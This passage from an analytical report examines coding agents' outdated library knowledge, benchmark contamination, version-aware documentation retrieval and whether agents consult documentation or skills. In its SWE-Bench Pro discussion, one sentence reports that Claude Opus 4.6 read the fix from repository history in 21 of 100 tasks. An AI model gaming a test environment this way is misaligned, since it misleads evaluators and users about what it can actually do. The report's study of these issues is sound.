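| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 116% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 81% |

Chen and colleagues tested the Gemini model only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of having leaked into training data. With the other three models, they also tried each change alone. Renaming lowered success the most, by 6.0 to 7.4 points, and rewording the bug report had little effect.

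The name `LedgerSuite` takes away what the model remembers, but it also replaces a descriptive word with a misleading one, which would slow down even a programmer who had never heard of Django. To check whether the misleading name itself affected the results, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks created after its release, with and without the disguise. It solved 17.27% both times.

That result is weaker than it looks, because the percentage corresponds to only 19 solved tasks. If the disguise had cut success by a quarter, as it did for this model on the older tasks, the number would have fallen to 14 or 15, and chance could easily hide such a change. The number of actions is better evidence. It rose by only 8% on the new tasks, compared with 76% on the old ones. If confusing names were the main problem, they should have added about as much extra work on the new tasks.

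The same figures give a rough idea of how much task difficulty matters. GPT-5.4-mini scored 29.5 points lower on the new tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. Disguising the old tasks narrowed the gap by 11.2 points, leaving 18.3. The disguise may not have erased everything the model remembered, but most of the remaining gap is probably due to the new tasks being harder. Attributing the whole gap to memorization would overestimate its effect by a factor of two or more.

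### New tasks and private code

The same caution applies to benchmarks of recent tasks. *SWE-rebench* (2025) introduced a benchmark that keeps collecting new issues from GitHub, runs every model in the same simple agent and flags results on issues older than the model. AI Productivity reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.3% of the 57 problems on the SWE-rebench leaderboard for January and February 2026, and GPT-5.2 solved 64.4%. The models' developers had reported about 80% for both on SWE-bench Verified. The gap was similar or larger in 2025. According to Paper Notes' summary of *SWE-rebench*, DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 21.3% on newer tasks.

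With only 57 problems, a score could be off by around ten points in either direction, and the developers probably used different agents and settings. The tasks may differ too. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) found its newer tasks harder than those in older benchmarks, especially when a fix involved several files or a large codebase, which makes a task harder regardless of its date.

Using recent tasks also protects only against remembered solutions. A model trained on Django's code keeps most of its advantage on a new Django bug. Even the protection against remembered solutions is incomplete. Badertdinov, one of SWE-rebench's developers, argued in a talk published by AI Engineer (2026) that splitting tasks by date is necessary and screens out suspect tasks, but doesn't guarantee that the rest are clean. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes DeepSWE, a set of 113 original tasks whose developers wrote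 the reference solutions themselves and never merged them into the public projects. That makes a remembered fix less likely, but the 91 repositories are still public.

Private code comes closest to most readers' situation. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, took 731 tasks from 11 public repositories and 276 from 18 codebases belonging to startups, which outsiders cannot read. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, collected later results for both sets in September 2026. These four models used the same agent program on both:

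| Model | Public | Private | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

The margin of error on each difference is about seven points, so the gap for Opus 4.6 could be chance, but the other three probably aren't. Larger reported gaps often come from mismatched runs. Morph's full table lists GPT-5 at 41.8% on public code and 14.9% on private code, a gap of about 27 points. An earlier comparison by Scale Labs, the company behind the benchmark, had GPT-5 at 23.1% and 14.9%, a gap of about eight points. The 41.8% score came from a later run, apparently with looser limits on the agent's work.

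Even in matched runs, the startups' tasks may be harder. The public scores also have problems. Some of the test environments contained the repository's full history, including the fix, and Morph cites a developer who found Claude Opus 4.6 using it in 21 of 100 tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, for example because the tests require details that the instructions never mention. There is no comparable audit of the private set. A reasonable estimate of the gap for models from the first half of 2026 is five to fifteen points, and unfamiliarity may account for only part of it.

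The newest models solve almost all of the public tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, a revised version of the benchmark, Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4%, Gemini 4 Argon at 99.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 99.1%. Those tasks come from public repositories, so the scores don't show how the models would do on a startup's code. In September, neither Fable 5.1 nor GPT-6 Astra had a result on the private set. The gap may be much smaller now than it was for the models in the table.

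### Agents that can read and run the code

There is good evidence that an agent can make up for much of what it doesn't remember about a project by reading it. When Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories in their experiment, DeepSeek-v4-Flash lost 8% of its original success rate, while GPT-5.4-mini lost 24%. Of the three models that attempted all 500 tasks, DeepSeek-v4-Flash took the most actions and GPT-5.4-mini the fewest. More than 80% of the extra actions in both models were exploration, such as searching and reading files. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 but arrived at the same fix. The comparison between models is only suggestive, because they differ in many ways besides how much they explore.

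*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared 138 tasks from 12 niche repositories with 300 from well-known ones. Without any special instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 40.7 steps on the niche projects and 54.4 on the well-known ones. GPT-5.2 averaged 12.1 and 12.5, and only the smallest of the four models needed more steps on the niche projects. This is evidence against the idea that obscure code makes an agent take extra steps, although the niche tasks also had more carefully written descriptions, which would reduce the need to search.

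Running the code and showing the model any errors also helps. When Misra and colleagues showed models the error from a failed test and let them try again, success on separate hidden tests rose from 48.8% to 65.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 44.2% to 68.0% for GPT-4.1-mini. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones probably recover from errors better. But the errors came from tests written for the specific library version. Without such tests, the model sees an error only if the outdated code crashes.

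Reading and running code therefore helps more with covariate shift than with concept shift. An agent that opens the sensor library will probably find the −999, but it is less likely to open seaborn to check a parameter when that parameter appears in thousands of examples and the code produces a chart.

### Signs that a project is far from the training data

A lack of public text is the most reliable sign that code is unlike a model's training data. If a search of public code and package indexes finds nothing about a library, or if the library was first released after the model's cutoff, the model was almost certainly not trained on it. Finding plenty of text is weaker evidence that the model was trained on the relevant code, because the text may describe another version.

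A team can also repeat Liang and colleagues' test on its own project. The team takes twenty closed bug reports, removes any file paths, and asks the model, with its tools switched off, which file needed changing in each case. It then does the same for a well-known public project of similar size. A much lower score on the team's own code is fairly good evidence that the model doesn't know the project. A high score is weaker evidence that it does, because the model may be able to guess the file from the report, as when a bug in the chart is in `chart.py`. With only twenty reports, the test can reveal only large differences between the projects.

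Calls to functions that the project doesn't contain are strong evidence, and a program can find them automatically. Their absence is less informative, particularly if the agent has just read the relevant files.

Long exploration before the first edit is a weak sign that a model's advice is unreliable. DeepSeek-v4-Flash took about four times as many actions as GPT-5.4-mini even on the original tasks, so an action count is useful only when compared with the same model's counts on similar work. The model's own expressions of doubt are an even weaker sign, since GPT-OSS-120B gave many wrong answers about news after its cutoff.

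None of these signs shows that the answer to a familiar-looking request has changed. A deprecation warning does, and it is very reliable, but only if the library's maintainers added one and somebody reads the program's output. Repeated corrections are another good sign. If the office's staff have to remove the same parameter or the same treatment of missing hours from several unrelated changes, the model's usual answer is probably wrong for their project. This sign comes late, because someone has to notice the first few mistakes without it.

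## Putting current documentation in front of the model

Once a team knows which functions a model gets wrong, it can give the model the documentation for those functions. Retrieval automates this. When a request arrives, a program finds relevant text and adds it to the model's context. But the program may supply the wrong text, most often documentation for another version of the library, or the model may write outdated code even when it has the right text.

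Suppose the weather office also has a small forecasting program whose dependency file contains `torch==2.0.1`. The program uses `torch.nn.Transformer`, a ready-made neural network from PyTorch. Someone asks the coding agent to switch off the network's bias terms, which are constants that its layers add to their results. PyTorch 2.1 added a `bias` parameter for this, but a call that uses it in version 2.0 will stop with an error.

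### Finding the installed version and its documentation

The first step is to read the version from the dependency file. The office's file gives an exact version, but many files don't. A line such as `torch>=2.0` allows any later version, and a library that the project uses only through another library may not be listed. Someone may also have upgraded the installed copy without editing the file. Running a command such as `pip show torch` in the program's environment is safer.

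The next step is to select documentation for that version. A web search can easily lead to the newest page, which describes `bias`. A model that follows that page will write a call that fails on the office's computer. The right page may also be missing or incomplete. Cipollone and colleagues found that `torch.Size` had been part of PyTorch since its earliest releases but didn't appear in the official documentation until version 2.4, in July 2024.

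Reading the installed library avoids most of these problems. In Python, `help(torch.nn.Transformer)` prints the signature and description from the copy that the program will run, and the agent can also read the source code. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues, 2026) describes a retrieval system that works this way. It takes each library's version from files such as `requirements.txt`, finds or installs the source code for that version, and searches it together with the project's own code. One task needed a function from w3lib, a library for handling web pages. A model given only the import line wrote the parameter as `base_url`, and the code crashed because the installed version expects `baseurl`. With the library's source in its context, the model got the parameter right.

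### Splitting and ranking

An agent can skip this step and look up a function directly if it has the function's name. It needs to search when the request is in ordinary words, such as "switch off the bias terms".

The retrieval program cuts the documentation into chunks, often of a few hundred tokens. An embedding model then converts the request and each chunk into lists of numbers, or vectors, and gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. For a request vector *q* and a chunk vector *d*, the usual measure is the cosine similarity:

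similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The cosine similarity of two texts' vectors is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The program puts the highest-ranked chunks of documentation, often five, into the model's context.

A version number has little effect on this score. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) searched several versions of PyTorch's documentation for the default value of `bias` in version 2.0. The pages for versions 2.1 to 2.5 came first, and the page for 2.0 came last of seven. The later pages all discuss `bias`, but the correct page never mentions it. When a question is about something a version lacks, the page for that version can easily score lowest.

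The remedy is to label each chunk with its document and version, and to discard chunks for other versions before ranking the rest. Stuhlmann and colleagues tested this on 869 questions about software documentation. GPT-5.4-mini answered 40.5% correctly with ordinary retrieval and 87.4% with a version-aware index. Across four models, the gain ranged from 21 to 47 percentage points. Their index stored the versions in a graph database, but a plain filter on the labels did about as well (85.5%, against 86.1% for the graph in the same comparison), so a team doesn't need a graph database. The gain is probably smaller for someone who only wants to look up one function. Half of the test questions were about which versions existed or what had changed between them, and ordinary retrieval is poorly suited to both.

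Questions about changes matter for an upgrade, though. There may be no page that says when a parameter first appeared, so someone would have to compare two versions to find out. Stuhlmann and colleagues had a program compare successive versions in advance and store the differences. This raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 59% to 86% on changes that no document mentioned. Before upgrading SciPy, the office should therefore give the model the new pages along with the release notes or a comparison of the old and new signatures.

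A search can also return too little. In GitChameleon 2.0, the benchmark by Misra and colleagues, the relevant documentation for 188 of the 328 problems was spread across two or three documents. Splitting even a single page can separate a signature from the notes on its parameters.

In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much imperfect search lowers a model's success rate. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, 1,670 tasks that it had failed without documentation. It solved 71.4% when they supplied the material for the right function and 51.0% when they supplied the top five search results. On the 960 tasks where every search setup they compared had found the right function, the gap was still 6.4 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the search returned only part of the material, or that the other results distracted the model. But those tasks account for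 less than four of the 20 points lost overall. The rest came from tasks where at least one setup had missed the function, so better search would probably help more than better handling of distractions.

### What to put in the context

Liu and colleagues also tested which parts of the documentation help. Usage examples alone gave 67.2% success, compared with 43.0% for the function's name and parameter list. Adding the parameter list to the examples made almost no difference for new functions (68.5% to 69.1%), but it raised success from 61.2% to 71.4% for functions whose signature had changed. An example that leaves out the changed parameter doesn't show that the signature is different. The extra benefit for changed functions appeared in all six models tested, though the largest had only 32 billion parameters.

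For a changed function, a sensible selection of documentation is the exact version, the full current signature, a short example that uses the changed part, and the sentence from the release notes that describes the change. Pages for other versions should be left out unless the task is to compare them.

### When the model ignores the documentation

A context-memory conflict occurs when the context contradicts what the model learned in training. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the documentation for `unique_values`, a function introduced in NumPy 2.0.0, and asked for an example of its use. The model wrote `unique_values = np.unique(array)`, which calls the older function and uses the new function's name for a variable.

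Even with the current documentation in front of it, a model can still produce the old call because the training data contains many examples of it. The same can happen when the request gives a version number. A similar name may make the error more likely, and the error can occur even if the model doesn't detect the conflict between the documentation and its training data.

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, deliberately created such conflicts. They had three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, solve programming problems, then told each model that a function or operator in its solution was deprecated and asked again. All three usually kept using it, but the two larger models complied more often than the smallest. On questions about capital cities, however, the larger models relied on memory more than the smallest did.

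Some of this resistance is reasonable, because the announcements were false and Python is unlikely to deprecate a basic operator. A model that followed everything in its context would also follow the PyTorch 2.1 page in a project that uses 2.0. Supplying the right version becomes more important as models get better at following documentation.

### A test with 270 real changes

Ashik and colleagues studied the problem using 270 real library changes, 118 from SciPy and the rest from other Python libraries for data analysis and machine learning. They tested eleven models: three sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, three of CodeLlama, four of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, and GPT-4o mini. For each change, the model had to write a short program that used the updated function correctly.

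In one setup, the model received only a change note, such as the one about the removal of `scipy.histogram`. In another, it also received the function's documentation, including its signature and parameters. Neither setup involved search, so the results show how well models use the right text once they have it.

Ashik and colleagues used two measures. The adoption rate is the share of programs that made at least some attempt to use the updated function or parameter, even if they got it wrong. GPT-5 mini made this judgment, and it agreed with human reviewers on 91.4% of a sample of 1,000. The executable rate is the share of those adopting programs that ran without an error on the exact library version that introduced the change. Multiplying the two gives a rough share of all programs that both adopted the change and ran:

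| | Change note only | Note and documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | 74.64% | 92.87% |
| Executable rate | 42.55% | 66.36% |
| Product | about 32% | about 62% |
| Share from the underlying counts | 34% | 58% |

The product is approximate because the published rates are averages over 33 combinations of model and kind of change. Each combination has the same weight, so the 45 deprecated or removed functions count as much as the 128 modified ones. Multiplying averages also ignores any tendency for the two rates to rise and fall together. The last row avoids both problems by dividing the number of programs that ran by the total, 2,970. By either calculation, documentation nearly doubled the share.

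Even these figures are somewhat generous. A program counted as a success if it ran, whether or not its result was right.

### Why modified functions were harder

These rates are averages of the published results for each kind of change, with documentation supplied. For the last column, the prompts also included instructions to reason first and check the answer afterwards.

| Kind of change | Adopted | Ran, of those adopted | Ran, with reasoning and self-check |
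|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated or removed | 94.8% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| Modified | 87.1% | 58.2% | 67.9% |
| New | 96.7% | 63.7% | 74.8% |

A removed function usually has a replacement that the model was already trained on. Ashik and colleagues found that 27 of the 45 cases in that group predate December 2023. A new function has an unfamiliar name, so the model is more likely to use the documentation. A modified function keeps its name and most of its parameters, so the old call still looks right. Even after the self-check, the most common adoption failure for modified functions was using the right function but ignoring the change to its parameters.

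The executable rates are weaker evidence for this explanation than the adoption rates. CodeLlama-13B's code ran successfully for only 14% of the modified functions it adopted, down from 42% without the documentation. Without this model, the average for modified functions would be 62.6%, almost the same as for new ones. GPT-4o mini also did about equally well on both, at 70% and 71%. The adoption rates have a weakness too, because the test was stricter for modified functions. Any attempt to call a new function counted as adopting it, while a program that called a modified function also had to reflect the change.

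### What self-checking added

Asking the models to reason about the documentation before writing code raised the executable rate only from 66.4% to about 68%. Ashik and colleagues then added a self-check. For a deprecated function, the model had to confirm that the old function didn't appear in the code, that the new one had all its required parameters, that no arguments were invented, and that the code was valid Python. If any check failed, the model had to write the program again.

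The executable rate rose to about 73.9%, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 11.33% over documentation alone. CodeLlama-13B's recovery from 14% to 64% accounts for nearly half of the improvement on modified functions. The self-check was tested only together with the reasoning instruction, so its effect alone is unknown. A team could easily add similar instructions to its own requests, though running the code gives the model firmer evidence than rereading it.

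With the self-check, 1,994 of the 2,970 programs adopted the change and ran. Of the rest, 195 didn't adopt it and 781 crashed. Ashik and colleagues had GPT-5 mini sort these failures, and its labels matched theirs in 45 of 50 cases. The percentages they report correspond to roughly these numbers:

| Failure | Programs |
|---|---|
| Crash unrelated to the change, such as a syntax error | 374 |
| Wrong parameters for the updated function | 208 |
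| Wrong assumption about how the function behaves | 125 |
| Change ignored entirely | 82 |
| Old function only, or old and new mixed | 56 |

Less than 2% of the programs fell into the last group. Some of the wrong parameters may also come from memory of an older version, but many of the failures seem to be ordinary mistakes by weak models. Others were small copying errors. GPT-4o mini correctly chose SciPy's new `cubature` function, but then asked for the integration rule `genz-malek` instead of `genz-malik`. Reviewers of code from a model that had the right documentation should therefore check parameter names and values closely, as well as looking for old functions.

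The study's main limitation is the age of its models, which were all trained on text that ended in 2023. Larger models in the same family generally adopted more changes, but their programs didn't consistently run more often. GPT-4o mini, the strongest model tested, adopted the change and produced a running program in 72% of cases with documentation and 80% with the self-check, so the averages understate its performance.

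### Retrieval for Rust

In *RustEvo²*, Liang, Gong and colleagues (2025) studied somewhat stronger models on Rust, a programming language with a new release about every six weeks. They collected 588 changes, 380 from Rust's standard libraries and 208 from 15 other packages, and had a language model write a programming task and tests for each change. The tests checked whether the code ran and whether its results were correct.

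Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had a reported average success rate of 34.9% without documentation for changes made after their cutoffs. The rate rose to 48.4% with retrieval and 57.7% when the correct information was supplied directly. Retrieval therefore closed about 60% of the gap between having no documentation and having the correct information.

The last figure is doubtful, however, because all five models' scores with supplied information are identical to their scores on the whole benchmark, which includes older changes that the models may already have known. In a separate comparison of 220 changes that came after the cutoffs, supplying the information raised the average only from 32.5% to 41.4%. DeepSeek-v3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro appear in both comparisons, with almost the same starting scores. DeepSeek-v3 reached 46.5% with retrieval and 46.4% with supplied information,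 and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42.9% and 42.7%. For these two models, retrieval seems to have worked as well as supplying the right text. But they still failed more than half of the tasks either way, which is the more serious problem.

Supplied information helped more with changes made before the models' knowledge cutoffs, raising the average from 56.1% to 70.9%. Models may use documentation more effectively when it covers something in their training data, although the later tasks may simply have been harder.

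The Rust results also give some support to the idea that subtle changes are the hardest. With the information supplied, ten models averaged 65.8% on newly available functions, 58.2% on functions with changed signatures and 38.0% on functions whose behavior had changed but whose signature had not. Unlike in the Python study, deprecated functions were also hard, at 40.4%, but there were only about 24 of them.

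### Do stronger models follow documentation better?

Le-Anh and colleagues' study, from September 2026, includes a more recent test. They took 316 tasks that use external libraries and ran each one with an older and a newer set of versions. These are the success rates for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and for Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot:

| Text supplied with the task | GPT-OSS-120B, older | GPT-OSS-120B, newer | Kimi-K2.5, older | Kimi-K2.5, newer |
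|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.7% | 36.8% | 31.5% | 41.4% |
| Library name and version | 28.6% | 36.1% | 35.3% | 44.3% |
| Official documentation | 30.8% | 38.0% | 35.6% | 40.4% |
| Installed source code | 33.0% | 39.1% | 37.7% | 46.3% |

Kimi-K2.5 scored higher throughout, but documentation didn't help it more. With documentation, it scored about the same on the older libraries as it did with the name and version alone, and lower on the newer ones. With this many tasks, gaps of two or three points could be chance.

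The models could have used the documentation and still benefited only a little. Of the 732 failures recorded with documentation, 424 were failed assertions, where the code typically ran but gave a wrong result, and library documentation often can't fix that. Le-Anh and colleagues also limited prompts to 4,096 tokens, which leaves little room for documentation. Source code did best in every column, but part of its advantage has little to do with versions. It reduced the number of failures by 56, and 20 of those were uses of an undefined name, as happens when an import is missing.

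Stuhlmann and colleagues report more encouraging results. GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from 2026, correctly answered 95% of the questions about the documentation's content when it was given text for the right version. Writing code is a harder test, because the model also has to apply the information.

Stronger models probably follow supplied documentation more reliably in code. GPT-4o mini scored highest in Ashik and colleagues' test, and the larger Llama models followed the context more often when programming. But none of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they can't show how much of the problem remains.

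A team can check this for its own model by repeating the test of 40 changed functions with the correct signatures in the context, but asking for a short program that uses the changed parameter. Asking for the signature alone would only test copying. If the model still uses the old parameter, missing information can't be the reason. The test doesn't show whether an agent would open the documentation without being told to.

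## Getting the model to consult the documentation

A coding agent with access to the right documentation still has to decide to open it. It usually does so when something seems to be missing, but outdated knowledge rarely seems incomplete. A model that remembers another version of a library can write a complete call, with a function name and matching parameters. If the call crashes, as one with `bias` would on the weather office's PyTorch 2.0.1, the error gives the agent a reason to look. But often the call runs, because models tend to fall back on familiar functions that still work in the installed version, as Cipollone and colleagues point out. The agent then gets no error message or failed automatic check to prompt it to open the documentation.

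### A search tool that the model never used

Cipollone and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool, let it reason before answering, and ran it on 16,444 prompts taken from public PyTorch code. Every prompt named the exact version the project used, but the model never searched.

The prompt format may have contributed. The system message told the model to replace a marker in the code and "Output ONLY the replacement text, nothing else", which could easily lead a model to answer immediately. Most searches would also have been wasted, because about 85% of the PyTorch functions in the test had the same signature in every version covered.

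But a search could have fixed some mistakes. In the main runs, without search or reasoning, Sonnet 4.6 got 23% of the calls to changed functions wrong, so a model that searched when it was likely to be wrong would have searched at least a few times. The trial is good evidence that a version number alone didn't lead this model to look anything up, but weak evidence of what the same model would do in an ordinary agent with a less restrictive request.

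### Do newer models look things up unprompted?

With news, some models do. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, asked five commercial models 200 questions about news from November 2025, after the models' cutoffs, and 200 general-knowledge questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those right. On 90 of the 152 where it didn't search, it answered that it lacked the information, so even a model that notices a gap may not use its tool. (Mistral Small's instructions discouraged unnecessary searches. By mistake, GPT-5 mini never received them, so the comparison isn't quite fair.)

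GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast also did better when a news question contained a year or a word such as "recent", as more than half did. On Pathirage and Srijomkwan's score, which runs from −1 to 1 and rewards searching and then answering correctly, they scored about 0.84 on these questions and about 0.57 on the rest. Requests for code seldom contain such a cue. News is also an easier case than an old library, because the model has no remembered answer that it might give instead of searching.

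*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that models are good at judging when they can answer from memory. It found that chat assistants are searching more over time, and that their answers scored higher on prompts where they chose not to search. The conclusion may be right, but the scores would also be higher if those prompts were simply easier.

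Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to a coding agent's actual work in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*. They gave agents without internet access programming tasks, an installed library and a folder containing its source, examples and documentation. When the prompt only asked GPT-5.6 Luna to use the library and write little code, the model never opened the library in 24% of trials. In another 24%, it only listed the files or printed the version. It skipped only well-known libraries, including pandas in 76% of the pandas trials. In 92% of the skipped trials, it still imported the library from memory.

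When agents did search the library, most of their search terms looked like function names, and only 16% to 20% shared a word with the task. Orlanski and colleagues describe this as checking the API the agent remembers. It can reveal that a function has been renamed, but it is a poor way to find a new function whose name the model doesn't know.

The share of trials in which Luna read documentation or examples before writing any code rose from 13% to 88% when the prompt suggested doing so, and to 100% with the most detailed prompt. The share of tests passed stayed between 84.5% and 87.3%, most likely because the model already remembered these libraries well enough for the tasks, which weren't designed to test outdated knowledge. A sentence in the prompt can therefore get an agent to read documentation, but these trials didn't measure how many outdated calls that would prevent.

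The reasoning effort setting mattered too. With the most detailed prompt, Luna read about two library files per trial at low effort and about fifteen at high effort, and the share of tests passed rose from 51.4% to 84.5%. In one low-effort trial, the agent searched a text-search library for a stemmer, which reduces words to their roots. It looked at only the first 100 lines of output and concluded that the library didn't have one. That trial scored 0, while all six attempts at higher effort used the built-in stemmer and scored at least 79.

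Stronger models don't necessarily read more. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score of the eight models that received the short prompt, but opened only 1.4 library files per trial, compared with 4.9 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A model that remembers a library well can save time by relying on memory, as long as the library hasn't changed.

Records of everyday use also suggest that agents seldom open reference documentation. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) examined 557 real coding sessions and found 3,033 interactions with documentation. API references accounted for 1.3% of them, while instruction files for agents and the agents' own notes accounted for 60.5%. Failures prompted only 7.5% of the interactions. The study covers files in the project, so it misses web pages and documentation inside source code. Still, it suggests that an instruction file is a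 good place to remind agents to read the documentation.

### Vercel's test of a skill and an index

In January 2026, Vercel, the company that develops the web framework Next.js, compared two ways of delivering documentation to coding agents. One was a skill, a packaged set of instructions or documentation that an agent can load when it judges the material relevant. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) reports that four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, start with only each skill's name and description and read the rest only if they decide to invoke the skill. The other was a list of documentation files in AGENTS.md, a file that many agents load at the start of every session.

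The tasks in Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* used parts of Next.js 16 that were missing from the models' training data, including `connection()`, the `'use cache'` directive, and asynchronous versions of `cookies()` and `headers()`. Vercel doesn't name the model or give the number of tasks or runs, saying only that it used retries to rule out chance variation. There were probably 19 tasks, since every pass rate it published matches a whole number of passes out of 19.

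| Setup | Pass rate | Tasks passed, if there were 19 |
|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% | 10 |
| Skill | 53% | 10 |
| Skill, with an instruction to use it | 79% | 15 |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% | 19 |

Vercel compressed the index from about 40 KB to 8 KB, probably two or three thousand tokens. Each line gives a folder and the names of the files in it. The files are in the project's `.next-docs` folder and match its version of Next.js. The list follows an instruction to prefer "retrieval-led reasoning over pre-training-led reasoning", which means looking things up instead of relying on memory. An agent working on caching can find the relevant file name in its context and open only that file.

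### Why the index did better

Vercel reports that the agent did not invoke the skill in 56% of cases. Its explanation is that an index in the context removes the decision whether to look something up. This is only partly true, because the index contains file names and the agent still has to open a file. But the agent sees the list and the instruction at every step, and a file name can show it a feature it didn't know to search for.

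With the added instruction, the agent invoked the skill at least 95% of the time but still failed about four tasks, so failure to open the skill can't explain all of the results. The order of work also seems to have mattered. When Vercel told the agent it must invoke the skill, the agent read the documentation first and paid too little attention to the project. In the `'use cache'` task, it wrote the page correctly but missed a necessary change to the configuration file. When told to explore the project first and then invoke the skill, it made both changes.

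The result for the skill without instructions is also slightly puzzling. If using the skill at least 95% of the time added 26 points, using it 44% of the time should have added about 12 points, or two tasks, but it added none. With so few tasks, that could be chance, or the agent may have opened the skill mostly on tasks it would have passed anyway. The 56% figure may also come from an earlier set of tasks, which Vercel replaced because some were ambiguous and many covered older functions.

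The index beat no documentation by nine tasks out of 19, a margin too large to attribute to luck. Its advantage over the skill with instructions is much less certain. If the two were equally good and differed on four tasks, one or the other would win all four by chance about one time in eight. The setups also differed in both their instructions and their method of delivery.

Vercel also makes the framework and wrote the tasks. It chose features that the models hadn't learned, where documentation helps most, so the gain on everyday work is probably smaller.

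Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* gives later results for more models. Its March 2026 scores cover twelve combinations of model and agent on 21 tasks. The average score was 64% without documentation supplied through AGENTS.md and 88% with it.

| Model | Without AGENTS.md | With AGENTS.md |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 86% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19% | 52% |

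According to a note under the scores, the second column shows additional tasks passed with the documentation. If the column counts only gains, it would leave out any task that an agent passed without the documentation but failed with it. The results also don't include a skill for comparison.

The newest models may have less to gain from consulting documentation. In December 2026, Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations*, which covers a different web framework, reported success rates of 100% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 and 97% for GPT-6.2 Astra. It doesn't specify whether the agents had documentation, so the scores could reflect better memory, more lookups or easier tasks.

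### How reliably agents invoke skills

Other evidence supports the finding that agents often leave skills unused, although how often varies greatly by model. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) made 83 skills available in 40 security reviews of blockchain programs. GPT-5.5 used skills in all 40 reviews in the agent program Codex, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro used none in the same program. Switching DeepSeek-V4-Pro to other agent programs barely increased its use of skills. The study concludes that the agent program has limited influence, but a model that almost never uses skills is a poor test of that, because the program might matter more for a model that sometimes uses them.

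The problem is worse when a task needs several skills. Lee and colleagues calculate that if an agent independently invokes each of four required skills with probability 0.6, it will invoke all four only 0.6⁴, or about 13%, of the time. They have designed a study of 20,400 trials to measure how names, descriptions and competing skills affect how often agents invoke a skill. An agent is also unlikely to choose a skill that has no description of when to use it. Lee and colleagues cite a sample from public GitHub projects in which 26.4% of skills lacked one.

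### Documentation inside the package

According to Next.js (2026), the package that a project installs has included the full documentation as plain text files since version 16.2 in March 2026, and new projects get an AGENTS.md file with instructions for agents to read the relevant page before writing code. Upgrading the framework also replaces the documentation, so it always matches the installed version.

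An older project may still lack the instruction, so the Next.js 16.3 development server adds it to AGENTS.md when it detects a coding agent. The text is headed "This is NOT the Next.js you know" and warns that functions and file structure may differ from the model's training data. This gives the agent a reason to question an answer that otherwise looks complete.

With this change, the developers removed their skills for general Next.js knowledge and the similar tools on their documentation server. They kept skills for multi-step jobs, such as moving an application to a new caching system. The current Next.js guide also separates looking up facts from following a procedure. A user typically starts such a procedure by name, so it matters less whether the agent recognizes that it needs help.

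The guide cites Vercel's 100% result to support the packaged documentation. But Vercel tested a full index, and the new text only points to a folder. The March scores are probably more relevant evidence, since they came out one day before version 16.2.

Few libraries do all this for the user, but a team can write a similar instruction itself. The weather office could add this to its AGENTS.md: "Before writing or changing a call to SciPy or PyTorch, print its signature and description from the installed version with `help()`." The instruction takes up a few dozen tokens and needs no index. It works less well for finding new features, because the agent needs a function's name to look it up, so release notes or a list of topics would also help.

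The office should then check whether the agent obeys. It can pick ten functions from its earlier test of changed functions and ask for a short program using each one. The agent's record of commands will show how often the agent opened the documentation before writing the call. A rise from one in ten to nine in ten would be clear even in such a small test. If the agent reads the right page and still writes the old call, a stronger reminder to look things up won't solve the problem.

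### Code that works but is years out of date

Web pages are a difficult case because browsers keep supporting old techniques for a long time. According to LogRocket, an agent building a pop-up dialog or a tooltip may add JavaScript or another library for something the browser can now do itself. The result works, so tests pass and the agent gets no sign that anything is out of date, but the project ends up with more code to maintain.

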